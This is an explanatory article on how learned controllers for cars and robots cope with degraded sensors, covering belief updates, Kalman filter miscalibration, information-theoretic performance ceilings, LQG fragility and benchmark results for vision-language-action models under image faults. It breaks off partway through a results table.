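# Robust perception under sensor degradation: can learned controllers act safely on imperfect inputs?

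## What does a controller know when its sensors are imperfect?

Robust perception under sensor degradation is the problem of making a machine act safely when its sensors give poor, partial or false readings. It affects self-driving cars, drones, walking robots and robot arms, among others, and has become more pressing as engineers replace hand-written control rules with neural networks that learn from recorded driving or from trial and error in simulation. If a network was trained only on readings from clean lenses in good light, its training did not cover mud on the lens or a low sun.

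The *state* is the true situation of the machine and its surroundings at a given moment. For a car, it includes the car's own speed, the positions and speeds of everything nearby, the grip of the road, and the pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. The controller cannot read the state directly and instead receives an *observation*, which is what the sensors deliver at that moment, such as a camera image, radar echoes, and wheel speeds. The *sensor model* gives the probability of each possible observation in each state. The *controller*, which much of the literature calls a policy, is the rule that turns observations into actions.

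The smallest useful sensor model comes from a textbook chapter, *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012). The world has two states and the sensor identifies the right one 80% of the time, so a single reading is good evidence but not proof. In a variant, both states always produce the same reading, so the sensor provides no information about which state the world is in. Spaan traces all imperfect perception to two causes: one state can give different readings, and different states can give the same reading. Taking more readings helps a good deal with the first problem, but it can't distinguish states that always give identical readings.

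### How sensors go wrong

Engineers distinguish *observation noise*, the random error of a working sensor, from *sensor degradation*, a lasting or growing loss of quality caused by dirt, weather, wear, miscalibration or failure. For any fault, the practical question is what happens if the controller waits and takes another reading.

| Fault | Example | What further readings do |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Radar distances that scatter around the true one | Average the error away, if the errors are independent |
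| Bias and drift | A camera knocked out of alignment; a motion sensor whose zero point creeps | Repeat the error, or add to it |
| Missing values | Holes in a depth image | Help only if the holes move |
| Occlusion | A pedestrian behind a van | Add nothing until someone moves |
| Delay | A picture that is 0.2 seconds old | Arrive just as late |
| Complete failure | A dead camera | Never come, or repeat the last frame |
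| Weather | Fog in front of a camera and a laser scanner | Carry related errors from several sensors at once |

Averaging reduces random noise but not bias. If a hundred independent distance readings each have a random error of about 1 m, their average is off by about 10 cm. If they all run 1 m long, the average is still 1 m too long, and their close agreement makes them look trustworthy. Delay works like a bias that grows with speed. A car closing on another at 10 metres per second, with a reading 0.2 seconds old, has 2 m less room than the reading indicates. Complete failure is sometimes the easiest fault to handle, because a black image is hard to mistake for a road. A frozen image of an empty road is much worse because the controller can mistake it for a current view.

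In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of how robots trained in simulation perform in the physical world, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) describe real sensor noise as state-dependent, correlated over time, and not Gaussian (bell-shaped). It changes with motion, temperature, lighting and the surface in view. Depth cameras become less certain with distance and lose values where depth jumps at the edges of objects, where a gripper often has to close. Many simulators nonetheless add Gaussian noise of fixed size. They often leave out motion-sensor drift, delays in readings, and satellite-positioning errors caused by signals bouncing off buildings. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a controller trained on the simpler noise may overfit to it and then fail on real noise. They present this as a symptom for engineers to watch for and don't give a failure rate.

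Weather has its own row because it can disable a second sensor, the obvious remedy, along with the first. If two sensors fail independently, each for one hour in a thousand, both will be out together for about one hour in a million. That calculation doesn't hold in fog, which can impair both at once. Reliability engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, meaning one event that takes down several components. A car that drives by camera alone has no second kind of sensor, and a US crash investigation has examined such cars in glare, fog and dust.

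### When the state is known

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), which brought much of the theory of decision-making with imperfect sensors from operations research into artificial intelligence, starts with the simpler case of a controller that always knows the current state. This case is modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. The controller aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for each step of delay.

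In this model, what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, so the controller can choose the best action from the present state alone, without memory. The model assumes, as Kaelbling and colleagues state, that the agent has "complete and perfect perceptual abilities".

The *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) drops that assumption. It keeps the states, actions, probabilities and rewards, but hides the current state and adds a set of observations and a sensor model. Aljalbout and colleagues note that a POMDP reduces to an MDP when the sensors deliver the full state without noise, which is possible in simulation.

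One shortcut is to treat the latest observation as if it were the state. Any network that maps the current camera image to a steering angle does this. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a robot using this approach in an office building does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Adding some randomness to its choices helps a little by keeping it from getting stuck in a fixed loop, but does not get it to the right room.

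A toy problem that Spaan takes from earlier work shows exactly how much reward the shortcut can lose. The machine has two states that look identical to the controller. In each state, one of two actions moves the machine to the other state and earns a point, while the other leaves it in place and loses a point. The action that works in one state is the wrong one in the other. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a controller that could see the state would earn a point at every step, for a total of 10. A controller that always takes the same action, because it always gets the same observation, earns at best one point and then loses one at every later step, for a total of −8. Tossing a coin at each step gives 0 on average. A controller that remembers its last action and alternates earns at least 8, even though its sensor still can't tell the states apart.

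### Belief

A controller could in principle work from a record of every past reading and action, but the record would grow without limit. The standard solution is to compress this record into a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible states. The usual reference for this idea is Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), and Spaan also credits Ruslan Stratonovich and Eugene Dynkin.

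The belief changes in two steps whenever the machine acts and receives a new observation. It first moves the old probabilities forward according to how the world behaves. It then multiplies each state's probability by how likely that state was to produce the reading that actually came. In symbols, after action *a* and observation *o*, the new probability of state *s′* is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

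where *b* is the old belief, *T* gives the probability of moving from *s* to *s′*, *O* is the sensor model, and the division at the end makes the probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal and looks distinctive, while the other three look alike. The robot is equally likely to start on any of those three. Its moves succeed nine times in ten and otherwise go the opposite way, and a wall at either end stops it. The robot moves east and does not see the goal. It probably did not start on the second square, because from there it would probably have reached the goal. The belief is now 10% for the first square, 45% for the second and 45% for the fourth. After the robot moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability that it is on the fourth square rises to 74%, even though neither observation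 alone could distinguish between the three similar squares.

A correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains all the information the past provides about the present state. The best action therefore depends on the history only through the belief, and a controller that kept the full record could do no better. Except in small problems, finding the exact best rule for acting on a belief takes too much computation, which is one reason engineers use approximations, including learned ones.

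A controller needs the belief rather than a single best guess, because the right action also depends on how likely the guess is to be correct. Kaelbling and colleagues show this with an example in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. Opening the reward door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1 and identifies the correct side 85% of the time. The best rule is to keep listening until the controller has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the lead has to be five. The confidence needed before opening a door hardly changes (97% with the better sensor and 96% with the worse one, by the same arithmetic), but with the worse sensor the controller takes longer to reach it and needs more memory to keep count.

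If hearing accuracy drops to 65% and the rule stays the same, the controller still opens a door at a lead of two. It calculates a 97% chance of being right, but it is now right only about 78% of the time. Opening a door now loses about 15 points on average, whereas before it gained about 7.

### The gap to the car ahead

The tiger problem shows that, throughout this theory, a controller's belief is correct only if its sensor model is correct. Degradation changes how the sensor behaves, so a model of the intact sensor no longer matches it. The same problem arises with continuous quantities such as distance, where the calculation is short enough to show in full.

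A car estimates the gap to the vehicle in front. From the last few moments it expects 20 m, with a standard deviation of 2 m (the typical size of the error). A sensor then reads 26 m. How far should the estimate move? The usual answer goes back to Kalman's *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (1960), and the program that applies it bears the name Kalman filter. It is the belief update again, for the case where both the expectation and the sensor error follow a bell curve. The filter takes a weighted average, and the weight on the new reading is

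K = (prior deviation)² ÷ [(prior deviation)² + (sensor deviation)²]

In clear air the sensor has a deviation of 1 m. The weight is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8, so the estimate moves 80% of the way from 20 m to 26 m, reaching 24.8 m. The variance, the square of the deviation, also falls by 80%, from 4 to 0.8, leaving a deviation of 0.89 m.

Then fog raises the sensor's deviation to 6 m. If the filter's setting is updated to match, the weight falls to 4 ÷ (4 + 36) = 0.1, and the same reading of 26 m moves the estimate only to 20.6 m. If the setting stays at 1 m, the weight stays at 0.8 and the reading moves the estimate to 24.8 m.

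| Case | Weight on the reading | Estimate | Deviation the filter reports | Real deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.8 | 24.8 m | 0.89 m | 0.89 m |
| Fog, setting updated | 0.1 | 20.6 m | 1.9 m | 1.9 m |
| Fog, setting unchanged | 0.8 | 24.8 m | 0.89 m | 4.8 m |
| Fog, reading ignored | 0 | 20.0 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |

The right-hand column gives the typical error over many such occasions. In the third row, this error combines a fifth of the prior error with four fifths of the sensor error, which gives the square root of (0.2 × 2)² + (0.8 × 6)², or 4.8 m. That is more than five times the filter's stated uncertainty and more than twice the 2 m error it would have had without the sensor.

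So known noise and unnoticed noise do different kinds of damage. When the filter has the right noise setting, fog removes nearly all the value of the reading, and no controller could get much more out of it, but the reading does no harm. With the wrong setting the reading does harm, and here it makes the filter overestimate the gap, which is the dangerous direction. The filter's usual 95% range for the gap starts at about 23 m, but the correct calculation gives roughly a 90% chance that the real gap is shorter than that.

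In this example, an unnoticed rise in the sensor's deviation makes using the reading worse than having none only when the deviation exceeds about 2.4 m. Below that, the reading still helps, even though it is badly weighted. If the sensor is better than its setting indicates, the only loss is some precision. The harm comes from large, unnoticed drops in sensor quality, which fog, mud and glare can all cause.

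The filter's own confidence gives no warning either. The deviation depends only on the two settings, so it would have been 0.89 m whether the sensor reading was 20, 26 or 60 m. A mismatch between the expected and actual readings could give a warning. With the clear-air setting, readings should fall within about 2.2 m of the expected value most of the time, and a discrepancy of 6 m or more should occur less than 1% of the time. In fog, a discrepancy that large is ordinary. One such reading is weak evidence that the setting is wrong, since the car ahead may really have pulled away, but a run of them should raise doubts about the setting.

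Overconfidence can compound. A filter that understates the uncertainty in its estimate gives that estimate too much weight in the next update, and too little to the readings that would correct it. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (2024) describes this in filters for nonlinear systems, where in some cases the actual error grows as the sensor gets better. The overconfidence there comes from approximation inside the filter rather than a change in the sensor, so the paper is evidence of what misplaced confidence does, but not of how often fog causes it.

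Most learned controllers contain no such setting for an engineer to correct. Aljalbout and colleagues observe that in practice the belief is often replaced by a compact set of features that a network extracts directly from images and from the robot's sensing of its own body. Anything the network has learned about its camera's reliability is spread across its weights, along with everything else it has learned. Finding the equivalent of "1 m" or "6 m" in those weights is rarely practical, so claims about what a learned controller can do under bad sensing must rest mostly on its behavior.

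### Tolerance, inference and recognition

Three different abilities can keep a machine safe when its sensors are imperfect. Papers on robustness often don't distinguish between them, but showing that a machine has one is only weak evidence that it has the others.

*Tolerance* is acting well despite bad input. The car could have it even if its controller doesn't represent fog. For example, a rule that always leaves 10 m more than the car needs will usually absorb an error of 4 or 5 m. To test for tolerance, an experimenter degrades the sensor readings, keeps the task the same, and compares collisions or completed tasks with those of a clean run. Because any controller passes a mild enough test, the result can be interpreted only alongside the kind and amount of degradation.

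*Inference* is working out what is missing from memory, other sensors or knowledge of how things move. In the gap example, the expected 20 m is an inference. The clearest test compares two runs that end in identical observations, where a child walked behind a parked van in only one of them. If the car slows down only in that run, it is taking into account a child it can no longer see. A controller without memory cannot pass, because the same input always gives it the same output, or the same probability of each output.

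*Recognition* means detecting that perception itself has got worse and acting on it; a warning that leads to no action does not count. The filter would change its setting from 1 m to 6 m, and the car would also drop back or slow down. To test for recognition, the experimenter holds the scene fixed and varies the quality of the sensor. The controller should become more cautious, switch to another sensor or hand over to a person before it makes a serious mistake. It should do none of this when the sensor is clean, because otherwise a car that always drove slowly would get a perfect score.

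Recognition is the easiest of these to attribute to a controller by mistake. A car that slows in fog may have learned only that human drivers slow down when the picture is pale. A dirty lens on a clear day is a better test, because the human driver in the training recordings looked through a clean windscreen and had no reason to brake. A network that only imitates the driver will therefore have learned to keep its speed.

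A machine can also have one of these abilities without the others in less obvious ways. Good tolerance can hide a failing sensor, because the machine keeps performing well until the margin runs out. A machine can also make inferences without recognising that its sensor has degraded. The filter that keeps its old setting in fog combines memory and measurement by the correct formula, but produces a wrong estimate with high confidence. And a machine may recognise a fault but have nothing else to fall back on. A warehouse robot that stops whenever its lens is dirty is a nuisance, but a car that does the same in the fast lane of a motorway may cause the crash that stopping was meant to prevent.

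## How well could any controller do with a poor sensor?

Fog can remove information before it reaches the controller, and training cannot recover it. *Finite Reliability Representations* (2026), a mathematical paper on POMDPs, separates two losses that look the same in a test result. One occurs because the controller keeps too coarse a summary of what it knows, and a finer summary would reduce it. The other occurs because the sensor leaves the state uncertain, and it remains even for a decision rule with unlimited capacity.

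An engineer whose robot keeps hitting things wants to know whether to improve the controller or the sensor. This requires knowing how well any controller could do with the existing sensor. Solving the POMDP exactly would give that figure, but an upper limit is often easier to compute.

### A ceiling on reward

In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) derive a limit on how well any controller can perform with a given sensor, whatever the controller's size, design or training. The simplest version covers a single decision, with rewards scaled between 0 and 1.

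The calculation starts with the best average reward that a controller could earn with its eyes shut, by choosing one action and taking it every time:

R⊥ = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) r(s, a)

Here *p(s)* is the probability of each state before any reading, and *r* is the reward. The sensor then enters through the *mutual information* between observation and state, which measures how much the distribution of readings changes from one state to another:

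I(o; s) = Σₛ p(s) Σₒ O(o | s) ln [ O(o | s) ÷ p(o) ]

*O* is again the sensor model, and *p(o)* is the overall probability of a reading. The formula uses natural logarithms, so information is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A sensor that gives the same distribution of readings in every state provides zero information about the state.

To turn information into reward, Majumdar and colleagues use a *divergence*, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For two probabilities *p* and *q* of success, the usual one is

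D(p ‖ q) = p ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)]

It is zero when *p* equals *q* and grows as they move apart. Its inverse, D⁻¹(q | c), is the largest *p* that stays within a divergence of *c* from *q*. The theorem is that the best achievable reward R* satisfies

R* ≤ D⁻¹( R⊥ | I(o; s) )

In words, the blind score is the starting point, and the information in the sensor sets how far above it any controller can climb.

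The proof compares the real sensor with a random generator whose readings are independent of the state. No controller can average more than the blind score using the generator's readings. A controller only processes the readings it receives, and processing can't make two sources of data easier to tell apart. The divergence between the rewards earned with the two sources is therefore no larger than the divergence between the real readings and the random ones. If the generator imitates the sensor as closely as possible without access to the state, the divergence between the readings equals the mutual information.

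### A lane that may be blocked

Suppose the lane ahead of a car is equally likely to be free or blocked. The car can stay in the lane or leave it, and scores 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. Without sensor input, it scores 0.5 on average.

If the sensor errs 10% of the time, a reading reduces the uncertainty from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, so it provides 0.368 nats of information. Starting from a success rate of 0.5, the divergence reaches 0.368 at 0.9, so 0.9 is the ceiling. A controller can reach it by trusting the sensor. At 30% error, the information is 0.082 nats and the ceiling is 0.7, which trusting the sensor also achieves. With only one reading, a larger network or more training would not raise the success rate above the ceiling.

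The picture changes if the lane is free 95% of the time.

| Lane free | Sensor error | Blind score | Information (nats) | Ceiling | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.368 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.082 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.080 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 30% | 0.95 | 0.016 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

A sensor adds little when one action is nearly always right. Out of 1,000 approaches, the lane is free in 950 and blocked in 50. The better sensor raises a false alarm in 95 of the free lanes and correctly reports 45 of the blocked ones. Only 45 of its 140 alarms are right, so the best policy is to ignore them. The car therefore scores 0.95 with either sensor or with none.

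But that conclusion depends on the reward. A score of 0.95 means driving into a blocked lane one time in twenty. Suppose instead that the second action is to stop, which always earns 0.9, while driving on earns 1 in a free lane and 0 in a blocked one. Driving blind still scores 0.95, but the car should now stop at every alarm, which raises its average to 0.98 with the better sensor. A benchmark that counts a needless stop and a crash as equal mistakes can therefore hide the harm caused by a poor sensor.

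The ceiling is also loose in the last two rows of the table. A ceiling of 1.00 is true but useless. Majumdar and colleagues allow other divergences in place of the usual one, and since every resulting ceiling is valid, an engineer can use the lowest. With *total variation*, which for two success rates is the difference between them, the ceiling in the third row falls to 0.99, still well above 0.95.

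### Many steps, and three tests

A robot that acts repeatedly can take another reading after each action, so the single-step theorem isn't enough. The extension works backwards from the last step. At each step *t* out of *T*, the algorithm finds the best action that a controller could choose without the current observation, and adds the ceiling already computed for the steps that follow. It divides this total by the number of remaining steps, which brings it back between 0 and 1, applies the inverse divergence with the information in the current observation, and multiplies by the number of steps again:

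R̄ₜ = (T − t) × D⁻¹( R̄⊥ₜ ÷ (T − t) | I(oₜ; sₜ) )

The algorithm has to do this for every possible sequence of earlier actions. Nine actions over five steps make 59,049 sequences, so the method suits short tasks with few actions.

Majumdar and colleagues computed ceilings for three problems and compared them with what actual controllers earned. In the *lava problem*, a robot moves left or right along five squares, with a wall at the left end, a goal on the third square and lava on the fifth. It starts on any square except the lava, with equal probability, and earns 1 per step at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere, over five steps. With a sensor that reports a square at random, the ceiling is 3.5. A controller that ignores the sensor and always goes left, right, right earns 3.425, because that sequence leads to the goal from every starting square. By the same arithmetic, a robot that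 always knew its square would earn 4.1. A useless sensor therefore reduces the robot's reward by only about a sixth, because the task has a good plan that needs no sensor. Across the range of sensor accuracies, the ceilings were close to the exact optimum and took about 0.2 seconds to compute, compared with 20 seconds for the optimum.

No plan that ignores the sensor works well for catching a falling ball, because the ball is equally likely to drift left or right. The robot has to slide along the ground to follow it, using a noisy estimate of the ball's position and velocity. The comparison controller combined a Kalman filter with repeated planning a few steps ahead. Its reward stayed below the ceiling, and both fell in a similar way as the noise grew. With a noiseless sensor, the controller earned more than the ceiling for a sensor at noise scale 1, which proves that no controller using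 the noisier sensor could match that reward.

The third problem is closer to real robotics. A robot faces six randomly placed cylinders and picks one of ten paths after a single look with a depth sensor, which measures distance along several rays and sometimes misses an obstacle. The reward is 1 for a path without a collision, so the average reward is the probability of getting through safely. For a sensor with 5 rays, the ceiling is 0.79 (with 95% confidence, because the calculation relies on random sampling). A neural network with 50 rays got through about 86% of the time. So at least 7 percentage points of the failures with 5 rays come from the sensor, and better training can't remove them. A network with a sensor range of 1.5 m also beat the ceiling for a range of 0.9 m.

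The most practical use of the result is to compare sensors. Testing two trained networks against each other shows only which one did better, and the worse one might have caught up with more training. But if one network does better than any controller could with the other's sensor, more training could not close the gap.

### Where the ceiling is loose

Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, explain why the multi-step ceiling can be far too high. The ceiling is based on how much information each reading would carry if the system ran without feedback. A good controller keeps the system near its target, so each reading carries less information. If the positions and the sensor noise both follow bell curves, a reading carries ½ ln(1 + spread² ÷ noise²) nats. With sensor noise of 1 m, that is 2.3 nats for a vehicle that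 wanders with a spread of 10 m, but 0.11 nats if the controller holds the spread to half a metre. The multi-step ceiling uses the larger figure, and its error is greatest in the tasks where feedback helps most.

Their remedy uses costs instead of rewards and finds a self-consistent value. Suppose somebody claims a controller achieves an average cost of 10. To keep the cost that low, the controller must hold the state close to the target, which limits the information the sensor can deliver. If that much information can only bring the cost down to 14, the claim is false. Raising the claimed cost loosens the limit on information and so lowers the cost that the information permits. No controller can achieve a cost below the value at which the two are equal.

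On a simple linear problem whose optimal cost is known, this limit was over 80% of that cost at moderate sensor noise. On a harder problem, in which a simplified car has to follow a target, it stayed informative at every noise level, while the version based on uncontrolled states gave no useful limit. The limit also applies to continuous actions and costs without an upper bound, which the earlier method could not handle. The numerical result is a certified limit only under further conditions on the dynamics and the cost, because otherwise the computation may miss the true minimum.

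Both methods leave the most important problem for degraded sensors unsolved, because someone still has to supply the sensor model. Majumdar and colleagues begin by asking whether a car with only cameras has a lowest achievable collision rate. To answer this, their method would need the probability of every camera image in every traffic situation, for every amount of dirt on the lens. A performance ceiling computed for a clean camera still holds for a dirty one if the dirt only removes information, but it is too optimistic. For future work, Majumdar and colleagues suggest searching a family of possible sensor models for the one with the lowest ceiling.

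### Estimate, then control

Long before this, control engineers had worked out exact optimal controllers for one class of problems, called *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) control. In these problems, the next state is a linear function of the present state and action, the sensor reading is a linear function of the state, and both have bell-curve noise. The goal is to minimise the sum of squared deviations from the target and squared control effort. The *separation principle* is that the best controller for such a system has two parts, which engineers can design independently. A Kalman filter estimates the state, and a linear rule, designed as though the state were known, converts the estimate into an action. In their Lund University lecture notes, *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström call acting on the estimate as if it were true *certainty equivalence*, and mention the space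 programme and aircraft design among the uses of LQG.

A one-step example shows why it works. A machine is off target by an unknown distance *x*, its action *u* shifts it, and the cost is (x + u)². If the estimate of *x* is *m*, with variance *v*, the expected cost is

(m + u)² + v

The best action for a given estimate is u = −m, whatever the variance *v*. A worse sensor increases *v*, the part of the cost that no action can reduce.

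So an LQG controller does not become more cautious as its sensor gets worse. In fog it gives the readings less weight, as the filter with the updated setting did, and then applies the same control rule to the resulting estimate. This is optimal only because the squared cost penalizes a gap 2 m too long and one 2 m too short equally, whereas a driver would consider the short gap worse.

The principle also requires a correct linear model, correct noise settings, and actions that don't affect how accurate the estimate will be. The tiger problem from the first section breaks these conditions. A controller that listens once and then opens a door as if it were certain loses 6.5 points on average, because the penalty is lopsided and listening again would have improved its belief. A car that edges forward to see round a parked van also breaks the condition on actions, since part of the value of the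 movement is what it reveals.

Even in the class of problems where the principle holds, the optimal controller can be fragile. Bernhardsson and Åström note that the linear-quadratic rule has generous safety margins when the controller receives the full state. The system stays stable if the actuator responds with half the expected strength or more, or if the loop has a phase shift of up to 60 degrees, a measure of its tolerance to delay. But *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed by counterexample that there are no guaranteed margins when a Kalman filter supplies the state.

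The counterexample has two state variables, one sensor and one actuator. The optimal controller for the system as modelled depends on *q*, the weight on deviations relative to control effort, and σ, the strength of the random disturbances. With f = 2 + √(4 + *q*) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), the loop is unstable if the actuator's strength exceeds its modelled value by a fraction of more than 1 ÷ (d × f). This margin is about 5.6% when *q* and σ are both 1 and 0.7% when both are 100, and raising them further can make it arbitrarily small.

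The error in Doyle's example is in the actuator, but in a loop with one sensor and one actuator, their gains multiply. A sensor that reads 6% too high would therefore affect stability in the same way as an actuator that is 6% too strong. Nothing in the optimal design protects against this small calibration fault. An optimal LQG controller may be robust or fragile, so engineers have to check each design. As a remedy, Doyle suggested making the filter slightly worse by designing it for more noise than is really there.

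Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, prove that a similar trade-off exists when a learned network extracts the state from camera images. An estimator tuned for the smallest average error on its training data tends to do poorly when the sensor's errors differ from those in the data. Training on more varied data reduces this loss of performance but limits accuracy under normal conditions. High accuracy with a clean lens is therefore weak evidence of how well the estimator will work with a dirty one. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) shows that, in a similar setting and under stated conditions, perception errors stay bounded as long as the controller keeps the system close to situations in the training data.

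### Balancing a pole through a camera

In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested whether learned controllers run up against limits like these. They used a simulated cart that has to keep a one-metre pole upright, and made the upper part of the pole invisible so that the controller could follow only the highest visible point. A low point moves almost exactly as the cart does, so its position carries little information about how far the pole is tilting.

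In control theory, any linear controller that keeps the pole up has a worst-case amplification of sensor noise of at least (pq − 1) ÷ |p − q|, where *p* depends on how fast the pole falls and *q* on how much of it is out of sight. As the visible point gets lower, *p* and *q* approach each other and this minimum grows, roughly as one over the point's height. For the dimensions of the simulated cart, the minimum is about 2 at a height of 0.9 m, 3 at 0.8 m and 4 at 0.7 m. Xu and colleagues treat this as a limit on all controllers because the system is nearly linear for small tilts.

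They compared two kinds of controller. One was a network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward), which received the last 200 position estimates, covering four seconds. The other was an H∞ controller, a standard design that minimises worst-case amplification, based on a linear model fitted to recorded data. Each controller received the point's position either exactly, from a depth image, or from a colour image. Separate networks estimated the position from the images, with typical errors of 0.03% of the position range for depth and 0.25% for colour. The table shows the share of 100 trials in which the pole stayed up for the full ten seconds.

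| Visible height | Learned, exact | Learned, depth | Learned, colour | H∞, exact | H∞, depth | H∞, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 100% | 100% | 58% | 76% | 66% | 35% |
| 0.9 m | 100% | 99% | 1% | 57% | 41% | 31% |
| 0.8 m | 100% | 69% | 0% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two problems compound each other, as the theory predicts. Hiding the top 20 cm of the pole did not harm the learned controller when it had exact positions, and the error in the depth images did not harm it when the whole pole was visible. Together they cut its success to 69%. With only the top 10 cm hidden, an error of a quarter of one per cent was enough to reduce the learned controller from near-perfect to one success in a hundred. Training also took longer as the visible point got lower and the images noisier.

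The theory doesn't explain why every trial in the bottom row failed, because it concerns how much sensor noise a controller must amplify, and with exact positions there is none. Xu and colleagues also built H∞ controllers from a model fitted to recordings of the full true state. At 0.7 m, using colour images while balancing, such a controller could recover from an initial tilt of 6.3 degrees, while the trials in the table started from tilts of less than 3 degrees. The tilt measurement began with the cart and pole at rest, whereas the trials added small random speeds. Still, the result is good evidence that the images at 0.7 m contained enough information to balance the pole, and that the learned controllers failed because training had not taught them to use it.

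## How much do present-day controllers lose when their inputs are degraded?

In the pole-balancing experiment, learned controllers failed on images that contained enough information to balance the pole. Most of the recent measurements of such failures concern *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot, usually an arm. Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate or turning on a stove. Many VLAs now succeed in more than 90% of attempts on LIBERO. Three research groups have made the tasks harder by damaging the inputs or changing the scene.

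### Noise, blur and fog in the images

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change: the layout of the objects, the camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and sensor noise. Each kind had about 2,000 generated test cases. The headline result, a fall in success from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, comes from changes to the camera viewpoint and the starting pose. A camera that has moved still takes a sharp picture, though from an unfamiliar place, and an arm that starts in an unusual pose has no sensor fault.

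In this benchmark, "sensor noise" means five image filters (motion blur, out-of-focus blur, zoom blur, fog, and textured-glass distortion), each applied at five strengths. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Model | Unchanged | Sensor noise | Camera viewpoint | Starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 75.8 | 66.4 | 24.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.4 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 76.7 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
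| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all tasks together | 97.6 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 30.6 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 73.8 | 58.3 | 36.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 51.4 | 16.8 | 43.7 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 19.3 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 12.2 | 0.3 | 30.2 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 25.3 | 4.3 | 50.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 17.6 | 4.0 | 41.1 |

Sensor noise lowers success rates by 10 to 70 percentage points. The average drop is 40 points, compared with about 60 for each of the other two changes. A controller's success rate on clean images doesn't reliably predict how large its drop will be. UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT differ by two points on clean images but by 51 on noisy ones.

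A second camera on the robot's wrist seems to explain part of the difference. The version of OpenVLA-OFT without one does 25 points worse under sensor noise, but Fei and colleagues trained it separately, so the comparison is not exact. They also simulated a dead camera by replacing the main view with black frames. Three models that still had their wrist camera completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the tasks. With both views black, success fell almost to zero.

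Combined faults do more damage than their separate effects would suggest. Fei and colleagues applied six of the changes to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs, with 2,000 runs per pair. If the effects were independent, one change that preserves 80% of the successes and another that preserves 70% would together preserve 56%. The pairs consistently preserved fewer successes than this calculation predicts, so testing one fault at a time overestimates how well a robot will perform with a dirty lens in poor light.

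### Twenty-two faults, and one average

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLAs under 22 faults, each at three strengths. Each model made 200 attempts at every combination of fault and strength, 13,200 in all, plus 200 with no fault. Only 13 of the faults affect sensing, ten through the images and three through *proprioception*, the robot's sensing of its own body. The other nine alter the instruction, the commands sent to the arm, or the objects.

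| Model | No fault | All 22 faults | 13 sensing faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% | 58.2% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 58.3% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 48.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 56.2% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 57.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 46.2% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 34.2% |

The last column combines the published averages for images and proprioception, weighted by the number of faults in each. The models keep 50% to 65% of their fault-free success rate across all 22 faults, and 43% to 61% across the sensing faults alone.

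A test with clean inputs can fail to separate two models that differ a good deal once the inputs get worse. AVA-VLA is one point ahead of CogACT without a fault, which is effectively a tie because one point is two attempts out of 200. It falls almost nine points behind when there is a fault, whether or not the non-sensing faults are counted.

These averages don show that a model can fail completely at some settings. The next table gives the results for π0.5, the model with the highest overall score, under seven of the sensing faults. Each cell gives the setting and then the success rate.

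| Fault | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel noise (share of the pixel range) | 1%: 74.0% | 3%: 71.5% | 5%: 70.0% |
| JPEG compression (quality setting) | 90: 74.5% | 50: 68.0% | 20: 59.5% |
| Out-of-focus blur (width in pixels) | 0.5: 72.5% | 1.7: 27.0% | 4: 0% |
| Motion blur (length in pixels) | 5: 65.0% | 9: 34.5% | 15: 0.5% |
| Part of the image covered | 10%: 62.0% | 20%: 45.0% | 40%: 21.5% |
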